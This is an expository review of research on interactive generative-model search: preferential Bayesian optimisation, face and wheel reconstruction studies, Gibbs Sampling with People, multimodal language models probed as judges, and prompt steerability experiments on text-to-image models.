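Most of these systems use preferential Bayesian optimisation, which González, Dai and colleagues set out in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) for choices between two options. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020) extends it to sets of more than two. The method assumes that the user has some level of satisfaction, *f*, with every possible output, and that *f* is highest at the target. Nobody can observe *f* directly, and people find it hard to put a number on it. Comparing two options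 is often easier than rating either one, as *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) points out.

With four candidates, a round goes like this:

1. The program generates outputs from four latent codes.
2. The user picks the output closest to the target.
3. The program updates its estimate of *f* to fit all the choices so far.
4. It uses the new estimate to select four more codes.

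Step 3 needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one, which Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues use in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) to refine images after a text prompt, is that better outputs win more often but not always:

P(choose *i*) = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Suppose the target is the 8 by 2 rectangle from the introduction, and *f* is minus the distance between a candidate's width and height and the target's. The candidates are 7 by 3, 8 by 5, 4 by 4 and 2 by 2. The formula gives the first a 79% chance of being picked, the second 16%, the third 4% and the last about 1%.

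The program infers *f* from the user's choice with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every code an estimated value and a margin of uncertainty. The model assumes that nearby codes have similar values. If the user picks the 7 by 3 rectangle, the estimate rises for that code and its neighbours and falls for the other three and their neighbours. One choice therefore provides information about many codes the user has never seen. González and colleagues found that the assumption about nearby codes was key to reducing the number of comparisons in their tests.

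In step 4, the program has to balance codes that are likely to be good against codes whose quality is uncertain. One rule is to choose the code with the highest expected improvement over the best output so far. Suppose one code will almost certainly be 0.5 better than the current best, and another is equally likely to be 3 better or 3 worse. A worse output counts as zero improvement, because the user can keep the old favourite. The expected improvements are then 0.5 and 1.5, so the program shows the second code's output.

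González and colleagues suggest choosing comparisons by how unsure the model is about the probability that the user will prefer one output to the other. This uncertainty shrinks as answers come in. If the program always chose the comparison with the least predictable answer, it could keep returning to two equally good outputs, because the choice between them remains a coin flip however often the user compares them.

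### Searching a space with 512 dimensions

Bayesian optimisation works best with few dimensions, but a face model's latent code may have 512. Chong, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search*, dealt with this by getting more information from each round. Their program shows four images, each with a slider that sets its latent code's share in a blend, so the user can explore everything between the four images. The next round shows the best blend with three new suggestions. Users can also paint over parts of the image or mark areas to keep.

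Eight people used this system and iGAN, a drawing-based tool, to reproduce photographs of faces. Online judges compared the results, and 77% preferred those made with this system. But its users started from a random face, while iGAN's users started from a blank canvas, which probably explains some of the difference. The photographs may also have been impossible to match exactly.

Three other people matched faces that the generator had made, and in all three cases their final codes were closer to the target's with the new system. Even this distance is a rough measure of success, since Chong and colleagues had noticed that changing some of the model's dimensions often made no visible difference.

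Nakashima, Yang and Baba (2024), in *SwipeGANSpace*, wanted something simple enough for a phone. Their program shows one face at a time, and the user swipes right to prefer it to the previous face or left to prefer the previous one. The search covers only the first few principal components of a StyleGAN model, and each new face tests a new value on one of them. To choose the component, the program calculates a score for each:

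*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + √(0.5 log *t* / *N*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the share of tests of component *i* in which the user preferred the new face, *N*ᵢ is the number of those tests, and *t* is the current round. Suppose that by round 20 the program has tested one component ten times with six successes, and another twice with one success. Their scores are about 0.99 and 1.37, so the program tests the second component next, despite that component's lower success rate.

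In simulations with a target face, this method beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the search covered 8 or 16 components, but not when it covered 4. Fourteen people then used it to make avatars for jobs such as lawyer and teacher, with no target image. Their ratings favoured the method most clearly with 4 components, where it had shown no advantage in the simulations. Each person tried each condition on only one job, so differences between the jobs may have affected the ratings.

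The participants' complaints are more informative. One wanted to change the glasses but found that "aspects other than glasses kept changing". Another disliked having to choose between two faces when neither was right. With a slider for glasses, the first participant could have made the change directly instead of waiting for a suitable suggestion. Some participants also changed their minds after seeing an unexpected face. That may be welcome when designing an avatar, but it would be a problem when matching a remembered target.

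### Wheels with nine parameters or five dimensions

The larger study in *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) kept the choosing task the same but changed the space the suggestions were drawn from. The generator was a set of drawing rules for car wheels. Nine parameters set the curve, position, angle and thickness of one spoke, and the program repeated that spoke around the hub.

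Most settings of the nine parameters produce an unusable wheel. Owaki and colleagues listed 2,450,000 combinations and removed any in which a spoke missed the hub or rim, stuck out past the rim, had a negative width or crossed itself. They also simulated the stress on each remaining wheel with 5 to 10 spokes and removed those for which the calculation failed. This left 30,502 combinations, about 1 in 80.

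They then trained a VAE on the remaining designs. The VAE took the nine parameters and a description of the spoke's shape, which another network had learned from pictures, and compressed them into five latent dimensions. The same optimisation method could then search either the nine original parameters or the five latent dimensions.

Owaki and colleagues first tested the spaces with a simulated user that always chose the candidate whose spoke overlapped most with the target's, as measured by the overlap score from the digit study. The simulation also included a compressed space trained on all the combinations, without screening. Over 100 targets, the screened space gave better matches and more usable wheels than the nine parameters, but the unscreened space did worse than the nine parameters on both measures.

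Reducing the number of dimensions did not by itself make the search easier. Without screening, nearly 99% of the training examples were unusable wheels, so the VAE mostly learned how unusable wheels differ from one another.

Forty people then did the task. In each condition, they had ten targets. For each target, they made 20 choices, each among four wheels, with the target in view. Half started with the five-dimensional space and half with the nine parameters.

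After 20 choices, the five-dimensional space produced greater shape overlap (*p* = 7.4 × 10⁻⁷) and a larger share of usable wheels (*p* = 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵). The *p*-value for overlap implies that the average gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of participants' gains. If those gains followed a bell curve, about four in five people matched the targets better with five dimensions. The best match came from the five-dimensional space for eight of the ten targets. People also chose slightly faster with it, taking 5.5 seconds per choice instead of 5.8.

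All the targets came from the 30,502 designs that had passed screening. This favours the five-dimensional space, which Owaki and colleagues had built to cover exactly those designs, while the nine-parameter search also included the other 99% of the 2,450,000 possible combinations. Targets drawn from all the combinations might have reversed the result. Using screened targets was sensible for a design tool, since a designer has little use for a wheel whose spokes miss the rim. But because of that choice, the result doesn't show that the five dimensions describe wheels in general better than the nine parameters do. Owaki and colleagues also warn that screening could exclude valuable unconventional designs.

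The nine parameters could reproduce every target, whereas the compression to five dimensions probably lost some detail. The five-dimensional search still did better, at least over 20 choices. With several hundred choices, the nine-parameter search might have caught up.

Neither the simulation nor the user study included a fairer comparison, a nine-parameter search that showed users only wheels that passed the geometric checks. If that search had done as well, the benefit would have come from hiding bad wheels and not from the learned dimensions.

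Owaki and colleagues also suggest that different spaces may suit different people. Nine participants produced at least one of the best matches with five dimensions, seven did so with nine parameters, and no one was in both groups. This is weak evidence, because groups of nine and seven picked at random from 40 people would have no one in common about 14% of the time.

### Targets that exist only in memory

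People can choose among suggestions even when they have no target to look at. A witness who cannot describe a suspect's nose may still recognise which of several faces looks most like the suspect. People also tend to recognise faces as wholes and find it hard to judge one feature in isolation, so comparing faces is more natural than adjusting features one by one.

Suchow, Peterson and Griffiths (2018), in *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity*, searched for faces with the help of groups. They trained a VAE on 3,353 portraits taken under nearly identical conditions. In each round, the program made several variations of a starting face by adding random changes to its latent code, and ten people ranked them by their resemblance to a target such as Barack Obama or "a young boy with red hair". The program then moved the starting code:

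new code = old code + step size × average of (score × random change)

The score was a portrait's average rank across the ten people. Suppose one portrait has a change of +1 in some dimension and another has −1. If the first scores 3 and the second scores 1, the total is 3 − 1 = 2, and the code moves in the positive direction. If half the group prefers each portrait, the scores are equal and the changes cancel out, so the search follows only the preferences that people share.

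Suchow and colleagues showed the faces from ten rounds of search for three targets and called each result a collective mental template. They did not score the faces for accuracy, and for the red-haired boy there was no correct face to compare with. Ten people may each have imagined a different boy, in which case the final face would match none of them exactly.

In *Usable and Fast Interactive Mental Face Reconstruction*, Strohm, Bâce and Bulling (2023) tested the idea on people's memories of real photographs. Users rank six faces by similarity to the one they remember, and do this 20 times with new faces each time. A ranking gives much more information than a single choice, since six faces can be ordered in 720 ways. The system then predicts a latent code for StyleGAN2 from all 20 rankings at once.

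Unlike the wheel system, this one does not adapt to the user's earlier answers. Strohm and colleagues generated 120 faces in advance for each of four groups, defined by sex and age, and everyone in a group ranks the same faces. A network then interprets the rankings. Training it took a million example targets, far too many for people to rank faces for each one, so Strohm and colleagues adjusted a face recognition model to imitate human rankings, using data from 215 people, and used it to rank the faces for every example.

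Human rankings were noisy. When two people ranked faces against the same target, the average correlation between their rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.267, so they agreed on which of two faces was more similar to the target about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. The network therefore has to combine a lot of weak evidence.

Twelve people each memorised one face and reconstructed it with this system and with CG-GAN, an older tool in which users mutate faces and edit features with sliders. They rated each result from memory and then again with the target beside it. Another 22 people each saw 12 of the 24 reconstructions, six from each system, and tried to pick each target from a lineup with three similar faces.

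| Measure | Ranking system | CG-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity judged from memory (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Similarity judged side by side (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Usability (0–100) | 85 | 59 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 27 | 43 |
| Time (minutes) | 10 | 17 |
| Correct identifications in the lineup | 55.3% | 56.1% |

Ranking was easier and faster, and lineup accuracy did not differ significantly between the two systems. Both did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. However, there were only 12 faces per system, and every lineup contained the target, which a police lineup might not. A similarity of about 4 out of 7 is also modest, and participants never thought a reconstruction and its target looked like the same person.

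Strohm, Bâce and Bulling later added a second stage in *HAIFAI* (2024), where users first rank faces and then use sliders to adjust features such as nose width and lip size. The identification rate was 60.6% in a new study with 18 raters. The design resembles the combination of map and sliders that some LatentGandr users suggested.

### Separating memory errors from model errors

A bad reconstruction from memory can have several causes. The user may have remembered the face wrongly or ranked the faces inconsistently, or the network may have interpreted the rankings incorrectly. The generator may also be unable to produce the target, since the targets were real photographs.

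These errors can also cancel out. Suppose a user remembers the 8 by 2 rectangle as 7 by 2. If a system reproduces that memory exactly, the user rates it as a perfect match, but the result is 1 unit too narrow. Another system makes the rectangle 1 unit wider than the user remembers, which matches the target but looks wrong to the user. Comparing the results with the target would favour the second system, even though it was worse at interpreting the user's choices.

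The ratings of CG-GAN suggest that using it may have changed participants' memories of the target. Its average rating fell significantly, from 4.8 to 3.9, when participants saw the real target, while the ranking system's average hardly changed. Three of the twelve participants said the target surprised them after using CG-GAN. Strohm and colleagues suspect that participants' memories had drifted towards the face they were editing, which was always on the screen. CG-GAN also took seven minutes longer, so some of the drift could be ordinary forgetting. If the interface does change the memory, researchers can't treat memory error as a fixed amount to subtract afterwards.

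Participants could use the same system once from memory and once, as a control, while looking at the target. The difference would show how much memory contributed. Strohm and colleagues' user study had no such control. *Revealing an Unattractivity Bias in Mental Reconstruction of Occluded Faces* (2024) used a similar one in an experiment on masked faces. Participants briefly saw a face, either masked or fully visible, and then chose the best match from three generated versions. Both conditions relied on memory, but only the masked faces required participants to imagine the missing part, so comparing the two isolated the effect of imagination.

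### Easier to use, harder to learn from

Choosing among suggestions seems to be easier than adjusting controls. At 5.5 seconds per choice, the wheel task took less than two minutes per target, and people found ranking faces less demanding than editing them. But choosing gives users little chance to learn what any dimension does. The four wheels in a round can differ in several dimensions at once, and the next four differ in other ways. Chong and colleagues' system has sliders, but each one controls the share of a particular image in the blend, and the images change every round, so users cannot apply what they learn about a slider to the next target.

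None of these studies asked people to explain a dimension, so none directly measured how much people learned. The simulated wheel user made progress towards the targets by comparing outlines, with no information about the dimensions, which shows that the task doesn't require understanding them.

People can even do equally well at choosing in an entangled space and a disentangled one. In the two rectangle models, the distance between any two rectangles' codes in model B is the distance in model A divided by √2. A Gaussian process that relies only on distance will therefore make the same suggestions for both models once the scale is adjusted, provided the search covers the same rectangles. The user will see the same pictures and make the same choices, although people using sliders would find model A much easier. A good result in a choosing task is evidence that the space contains useful outputs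 and that similar codes give similar outputs, but it is little evidence about whether each dimension has a meaning. SwipeGANSpace is a partial exception, because it tests one component at a time and so depends on which components it uses.

Users may also feel less in control. Owaki and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Liwei Chan and others in which Bayesian optimisation helped novice designers find better solutions but reduced their sense of agency.

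*DT-PBO* (2025) makes the program's model of the user easier to read by replacing the Gaussian process with a small decision tree, which splits the options by simple rules and estimates how much the user likes each group. It found good options about as quickly as Gaussian processes on eight test problems. A tree works well when the inputs are familiar quantities such as price or weight, but in an unlabelled latent space, users wouldn't understand a preference described as "dimension 3 above 0.4".

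Owaki and colleagues instead trained one dimension to match a measured property of the wheel, such as its stiffness or weight, by penalizing differences between the two. In the five-dimensional models, the correlation between the dimension and the property was about 0.99. A user who wants a lighter wheel can restrict the search to half of that dimension's range, which improved the matches in simulation. The other four dimensions remain unlabelled, and the method works only for properties that a computer can measure for every training example.

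## Sampling people's judgements one slider at a time

People can reconstruct a target by choosing among suggestions, even when the target exists only in their memory. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) went further and gave participants only a word, such as "lavender" or "trustworthy". Each participant adjusted one slider, chosen by the program, and the next participant continued from the result. The researchers wanted to find out which colours or faces people associate with the word, and how much those associations vary.

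### A chain of people

The procedure goes like this:

1. The program sets all the sliders to random positions.
2. It gives a participant one slider and holds the others fixed.
3. The participant moves that slider until the output fits the word as well as possible.
4. The program keeps the new setting and gives the next participant the next slider.
5. After the last slider, it returns to the first and continues for a fixed number of steps.

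The resulting series of outputs is called a chain. Gibbs sampling is a standard statistical method that draws examples from a complicated distribution by updating one number at a time. Normally a computer draws each new number using a known formula, but here a person's choice replaces the formula.

Suppose the word is "door" and the output is a rectangle with one slider for width and one for height. To keep the example small, each slider has only two positions, 4 and 8, and people share these expectations:

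| Width by height | Kind of door | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 8 | House door | 60% |
| 8 by 4 | Garage door | 20% |
| 8 by 8 | Barn door | 15% |
| 4 by 4 | Hatch | 5% |

The chain starts at 4 by 4. The first person gets the width slider, so the options are the hatch (5%) and the garage door (20%). The chance of picking the garage door is 20/25, or 80%. Suppose this person picks it. The second person gets the height slider and chooses between the garage door (20%) and the barn door (15%), with a 43% chance of picking the barn door. Suppose that happens. The third person gets the width slider and has an 80% chance of changing the barn door to a house door. If so, the fourth person, with the height slider, has a 92% chance of keeping the house door.

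The chain keeps moving between different rectangles. Over thousands of steps, about 60% of its outputs would be house doors, 20% garage doors, and so on. In this sense the chain samples from a shared mental distribution, because each output turns up as often as people expect it to. The first few outputs depend on the random start, so researchers often discard them.

### How people have to choose

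This works only if people's choices vary in the right way. If everyone always picked the most likely option, a chain that reached the garage door would stay there, because the garage door is more likely than both the hatch and the barn door. The house door is three times as likely as the garage door, but getting there takes two moves, and the first makes the match worse.

Harrison and colleagues assume that a person judges how well each slider position fits the word, makes a random error in each judgement, and picks the position that seems best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is similar to a bell curve, people choose by the same rule as in the searches among suggestions, with one added number, *γ*:

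P(choose *i*) = exp(*γℓ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*γℓ*ⱼ)

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is how well position *i* really fits, and *γ* increases as the errors get smaller. If *ℓ* is the logarithm of an output's probability, the chain samples from those probabilities raised to the power *γ* and rescaled to sum to 1. With *γ* = 1, it reproduces the table of doors. With *γ* = 2, house doors rise from 60% to 85% and garage doors fall from 20% to 9%. A chain that produces mostly house doors could therefore mean that people strongly associate the word with house doors, or only that they choose consistently.

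The theory also assumes that people consider every slider position and that their errors at neighbouring positions are unrelated, even though neighbouring outputs look alike. Harrison and colleagues expect these simplifications to do little harm. Differences between people may matter more. In *When Extremists Win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) studied a related procedure in which each person learns from the previous one. They point out that such chains reveal people's expectations if everyone shares the same ones, but that this assumption is often unreasonable. In simulations for the conference version of the paper, the learners with the most extreme biases systematically distorted the chain.

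Researchers can reduce the random error by giving several people the same slider and passing on their average setting. The chain then moves closer to the best match but shows less of the range of people's expectations. The average can also be a setting nobody chose, such as 5.6 when three people choose a width of 4 and two choose 8. For faces, Harrison and colleagues tried passing on the most popular region of the slider instead. This worked no better than the average, apparently because most people's settings clustered around one value.

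### Colours, voices, chords and faces

Harrison and colleagues ran 25 experiments with 5,178 participants. The first experiment used three sliders (hue, saturation and lightness) and eight words, such as "chocolate", "grass" and "sunset". Each word had five chains of 30 steps. For comparison, other participants used an older method, Markov chain Monte Carlo with People (MCMCP), in which a person chooses between the current output and a random variation of it. *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018) had already applied MCMCP to a GAN, using the choices of 50 people to find typical happy, sad, male and female faces.

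A separate group of 322 people rated how well the colours matched their words. The slider chains reached higher ratings in fewer steps than MCMCP, and averaging ten people's settings at each step raised the ratings further. The advantage remained after Harrison and colleagues accounted for slider trials taking longer. A plausible reason is that a slider setting can give much more information than a choice between two colours, which gives at most one bit.

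Typical examples get higher ratings, so MCMCP might have scored lower only because it explored more widely. To check this, Harrison and colleagues had people rate 4,000 random colours and compared these ratings with the chains. MCMCP had produced clusters of colours in the wrong places, including red for "grass" and blue for "lemon", so wider exploration doesn't explain its low ratings.

The method also worked on sounds. With seven controls for features such as pitch and speed, 110 people made recorded sentences sound angry, happy or sad. Other listeners rated the intended emotion about 0.9 points above the other two on a four-point scale. In a study of musical chords, participants adjusted two continuous pitch intervals to make a chord "pleasant", and their settings clustered at the intervals of standard Western tuning.

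For faces, the sliders were the first ten PCA components of a StyleGAN model. Harrison and colleagues ran three chains of 50 steps for each of six adjectives, averaging five people's settings at each step. Ratings from 179 other people rose during the first pass through the ten sliders and then mostly levelled off, although the method worked less well for "trustworthy". It did poorly in a follow-up using components 71 to 80, because those components barely change the face.

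The faces also reflect biases in the generator. In StyleGAN's training photographs, the men looked older than the women on average, and the generator somewhat exaggerated the difference. A chain for "youthful" could therefore drift towards women even if the participants did not associate youth with either gender. Harrison and colleagues recommend treating such results as exploratory and confirming them with experiments that don't use the generator.

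### A fixed procedure for a different question

With an ordinary slider panel, users decide which slider to move, how often to return to it and when to stop. In Dang and colleagues' study, people with plain sliders tended to work from the top down, so the layout may have affected what they explored. In Gibbs Sampling with People, the program sets the order and number of adjustments. In a chain of 50 steps, each of ten sliders is adjusted exactly five times, and the number of people who set each slider is fixed in advance. The chain still visits only a tiny part of the latent space, but running several chains from random starting points can show whether the result depends on where they began.

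This makes the results easier to compare, but the procedure measures participants' expectations, not their understanding of the generator. They only need to recognise which output fits the word best. Harrison and colleagues randomised whether moving a slider to the right raised or lowered its value, which made it harder for participants to use what they had learned in earlier trials. A successful chain for "fun" shows that the sliders can produce faces people find fun, but the participants may have no idea what any slider does.

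Chains can also come from one person. *PriorProbe* (2026) uses choices between two faces to recover an individual's expectations about emotional expressions. It saves time by using a classifier to restrict the suggestions to faces likely to show the emotion in question. This restriction could make it harder to find a person's idea of what anger looks like if that idea is unusual.

### How SliderSpace finds its controls

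To describe a judge's expectations slider by slider, researchers need to know what each slider does. Gandikota and colleagues designed SliderSpace, which runs PCA on summaries of a diffusion model's images, to find controls that people can understand. The summaries come from CLIP, and they also cover estimates of the finished image from each step of noise removal. The slider for each component *v*ᵢ is a low-rank adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights, which training adjusts to minimise

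1 − cos(Δ*φ*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ)

Here Δ*φ*ᵢ is the change in the image's CLIP summary when the adapter is active. The result is zero when that change points exactly along the component. Training uses many starting images, so that the slider has a similar effect on all of them. Gandikota and colleagues could find 64 directions in under two hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The components are at right angles, which makes two sliders less likely to make the same change. But this doesn't guarantee that each slider changes one nameable property, as with the PCA directions in StyleGAN. The sliders also inherit any biases or gaps in CLIP. In Gandikota and colleagues' user study, people found images made with the sliders more diverse than the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Participants compared grids of finished images, so the study did not test whether people could understand or use the sliders.

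Entangled sliders make a recovered distribution hard to interpret. In the four-door example, a researcher using separate width and height sliders would find that the height is 8 in 75% of outputs, which is easy to understand. With model B's sliders, whose sum is the width and whose difference is the height, the researcher would find that slider 1 is at 6 in 80% of outputs, which means only that the width and height add up to 12.

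In theory, a long enough chain recovers the same collection of doors either way, but entanglement can also slow the chain down. With a width slider, a house door becomes a barn door in one move. In model B, both sliders have to change, and the shape after the first change is not one of the four doors.

### Multimodal language models as judges

In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (August 2026), Cherep, Maes and Singh replaced the human judges with four language models that accept images: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B. They trained 64 SliderSpace controls on the image generator FLUX for each of four subjects (faces, objects, artworks and city photographs) and picked ten per subject whose effects looked recognisable and useful.

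The models were bad at moving sliders. They moved them back and forth, pushed them to the ends of the range or took tiny steps. Cherep and colleagues therefore had the program propose a random new position for one slider, and the model chose between the old and new images. This keeps the one-slider-at-a-time order but takes the two-way choice from MCMCP. Each model made 20,000 choices for each of 23 words, in ten chains.

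The table gives the median slider position for some of the face words, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with no preference would have a median of about 0.5.

| Word | Slider | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | Eyeglasses | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Fun | Smiling | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Trustworthy | Eyeglasses | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
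| Attractive | Smiling | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Attractive | East Asian | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Youthful | East Asian | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

All four models also set the "East Asian" slider below 0.5 for "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". Cherep and colleagues present this as a possible hidden bias that needs further study. Such a bias would matter if these models helped screen job applicants, but the experiment did not test whether the preference affects such decisions.

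The slider names may not capture everything the sliders change. A program compared images from the two ends of each slider with a list of possible labels, and a language model turned the best matches into a short name unique within the slider's group. For the "East Asian" slider, the second-best label was "bloodshot eyes", which could make a face less attractive for a different reason. The four labels after "eyeglasses" were all kinds of beard or stubble, so the link between glasses and intelligence may be partly due to beards. These labels are only rough matches, but they suggest that some sliders are still entangled.

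A median can also hide a preference for the middle of a slider. For "youthful", the middle half of Gemini's settings on the "feminine" slider lay between 0.43 and 0.61. With no preference, they would spread from about 0.25 to 0.75, but the median would still be close to Gemini's 0.49.

Many of the face chains had not fully converged. The usual check compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and a value above 1.1 suggests that they have not converged. The share of face results above 1.1 ranged from 49% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Gemini. Gemini also accepted few of the proposed changes, so its extreme medians might reflect more consistent choices (a higher *γ*) rather than stronger associations.

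The sliders also limit the results. When Cherep and colleagues ran chains for ten demographic descriptions, the chains for eight of them reached matching faces every time, but those for "hispanic person" did so only 20% of the time and those for "elderly person" never did. The absence of elderly faces from the chains for "intelligent" or "trustworthy" is therefore not evidence of what the models associate with old age.

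Cherep and colleagues also asked the models directly, by having them rate single images or compare images that differed in one slider. The answers showed weaker preferences than the chains did, and the two methods disagreed most where the chains' slider settings were correlated. This suggests that the models respond to combinations of features that single-slider questions don't capture. The researchers note, however, that a stronger preference isn't necessarily a more accurate result.

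### How the models compare with people

No people took part in the 2026 study, but Cherep and colleagues tested Qwen on the eight colour words from the original experiments, and its chains centred on the expected colour for every word. This shows that the procedure works when the answer is obvious, but it doesn't measure how closely the model's expectations match people's.

In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) compared GPT-4 directly with the human data from Harrison and colleagues on six of the words. They measured the difference on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Even with the best of four questioning methods for each word, the differences ranged from 0.80 for "strawberry" to 0.98 for "grass". Some of this is probably sampling error, because Zhu and colleagues divided the colours into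 1,800 groups and had only 500 GPT-4 samples per chain. Comparing two groups of people in the same way would show how much. Two-way choices gave the closest match for four of the six words, although sliders had worked better with people.

The results for faces can be compared only loosely, because the two studies used different generators and sliders. In Harrison and colleagues' human chains, people associated glasses and formal clothes with intelligence, and smiling with both fun and attractiveness. The four models also linked glasses with intelligence and smiling with fun, but three of them set the "smiling" slider below 0.5 for "attractive". This may reflect a difference in the faces available rather than a difference between people and models. Running the human version on the same FLUX sliders would distinguish between these explanations.

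## Reproducing an image with text prompts

Users of many image generators write a description, or prompt, and never see a latent code. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) adapted the reconstruction task for these models. They sampled an image from a model and asked people to reproduce it by writing prompts for the same model, instead of moving sliders as in Ross and colleagues' task. They wanted to measure steerability, meaning how well users can get what they want from a model, separately from what the model can produce.

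### Two ways to miss a goal

Let *r* measure how much a user values an output. The user wants output *g*, the best output the model can produce is *s*, and the user ends up with *h*. Adding and subtracting *r*(*s*) splits the user's shortfall into two parts:

*r*(*g*) − *r*(*h*) = [*r*(*g*) − *r*(*s*)] + [*r*(*s*) − *r*(*h*)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which even a perfect user could not close. The second is the steerability gap, the value lost because the user did not find the model's best output.

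Suppose a user wants an 8 by 2 rectangle from a model that can't draw anything wider than 6, and *r* is minus the total error in width and height. The best available rectangle is 6 by 2, so the producibility gap is 2. If the user stops at 5 by 3, the total error is 4, which is 2 more than the best available, so the steerability gap is also 2.

For a large image model, nobody knows what *s* is for most goals. Sampling the goal from the model avoids this problem. The model has already produced *g*, so *s* and *g* are the same, the first bracket is zero, and any remaining shortfall is a steerability gap.

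The drawback is that each model generates its own targets. A model that makes only simple images gives users simple targets, and may look easier to steer for that reason alone.

### Ten image models and five attempts

Vafa and colleagues tested ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2 and 3, FLUX, Photon and several versions of Stable Diffusion. They made 554 goal images using prompts from PixelProse, a collection of detailed image captions. Each of the 277 participants was given two goal images and had five attempts to reproduce each one. Other people then rated the results.

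The raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They gave Photon-flash the highest similarity scores and DALL-E 2 the lowest, and larger models did only marginally better than smaller ones from the same family. On DreamSim, an automatic measure designed to follow human judgements of similarity, the 2025 averages ranged from 0.52 for DALL-E 2 to 0.70 for FLUX-dev. All ten models came out between 2022 and 2024. No one seems to have repeated the study on the image models of 2026, so these scores may be a poor guide to current ones.

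Raters also compared each user's first prompt with the goal image and the image the prompt had produced. In 54% of cases, they thought the prompt described the goal image better. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that models often fail to follow a good description. But the prompts could also have been too vague to tell the two images apart, since raters who had to choose between images that fit a prompt equally well would split about evenly.

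More attempts helped only a little. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first image in 62% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The same result would occur if about a quarter of users clearly improved and raters were equally likely to choose either image for everyone else.

### Improvement without seeing the goal

On average, a user's best of five attempts scored 23% higher on DreamSim than their first. The best attempt can never score lower than the first, and it will usually score higher even if the user learns nothing, so this increase alone doesn't show that users learned.

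To estimate how much of the gain was luck, Vafa and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o the first prompt from each of 100 sessions and asked it for variations. GPT-4o saw neither the goal nor any generated images. The researchers made an image from each variation and recorded how far the best one improved on the user's first attempt, counting zero if none did. This blind procedure achieved 52% of the users' improvement with four variations, the same number of rewrites the users had, and 87% with 20.

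The increase from 52% to 87% is close to what luck alone would produce. If all the attempts were independent draws from one bell curve, the best of five would beat the first attempt by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the best of 21 would beat it by 1.89. The ratio of those two margins is 1.62, close to the 1.67 ratio of 87% to 52%.

Even so, the blind rewrites were not purely random, because GPT-4o was told to write "more detailed" variations. The goals came from very detailed captions, so adding any detail may have moved the images towards the general look of the goals. Resubmitting the user's first prompt unchanged would give a cleaner estimate of luck.

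The other 48% may not reflect learning about the model either, because users could see the goal throughout, while GPT-4o could not. Someone who looks again and notices a red barn they forgot to mention will write a better prompt without learning anything about how the model responds to words. Testing a rewriter that saw the goal but not the generated images would help separate the effect of looking at the goal again from that of learning about the model.

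### Evidence that people do adapt

The average score rose over the five attempts. For the eight models that let users choose a seed, DreamSim similarity rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth when users did not choose one. That gain of about 9% is several times larger than its margin of error, and luck alone would not produce an upward trend. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts* (2025) also reports significant improvement in a study where 20 people each revised their prompts ten times for ten targets.

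*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of learning from a larger experiment, in which 1,893 people each had at least ten tries at copying an image. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with hidden rewriting of their prompts, without telling them which. To score each prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target, which removed much of the effect of chance.

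DALL-E 3 users got closer to the target than DALL-E 2 users, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale based on CLIP. Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This raised similarity by 0.0084, about half the difference. The other half came from the prompts that DALL-E 3 users had written, which were 24% longer on average. Those prompts gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2.

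Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups' prompts should differ systematically only if people were responding to the images they saw. The difference in prompts is therefore good evidence that users adapt to a model. But the adaptation was small. The total difference between the models was 0.19 standard deviations, and users may have learned only that detailed prompts work better with DALL-E 3. The targets were also stock images from outside the models, so the results mix the producibility and steerability gaps.

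The hidden rewriting erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details that the target did not contain, or slightly changed the meaning of the prompt. Blind rewriting succeeded in Vafa and colleagues' control, but that control kept only the best rewritten prompt, while Jahani and colleagues averaged over all of them. The best rewrite can beat the original prompt even when rewrites are worse on average.

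A program can also do the whole task about as well as people. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists and laypeople tried to copy reference images, as did an agent based on GPT. On average, the agent's images were about as similar to the references as the human participants' images were.

### The part of the image that words do not control

A diffusion model starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different image. Even a user who guessed the exact prompt behind the goal image would be unlikely to reproduce the image. Part of the measured steerability gap therefore comes from the seed, and better prompts could not remove that part. Running the original prompt with new seeds would show roughly how high a perfect prompt writer could score.

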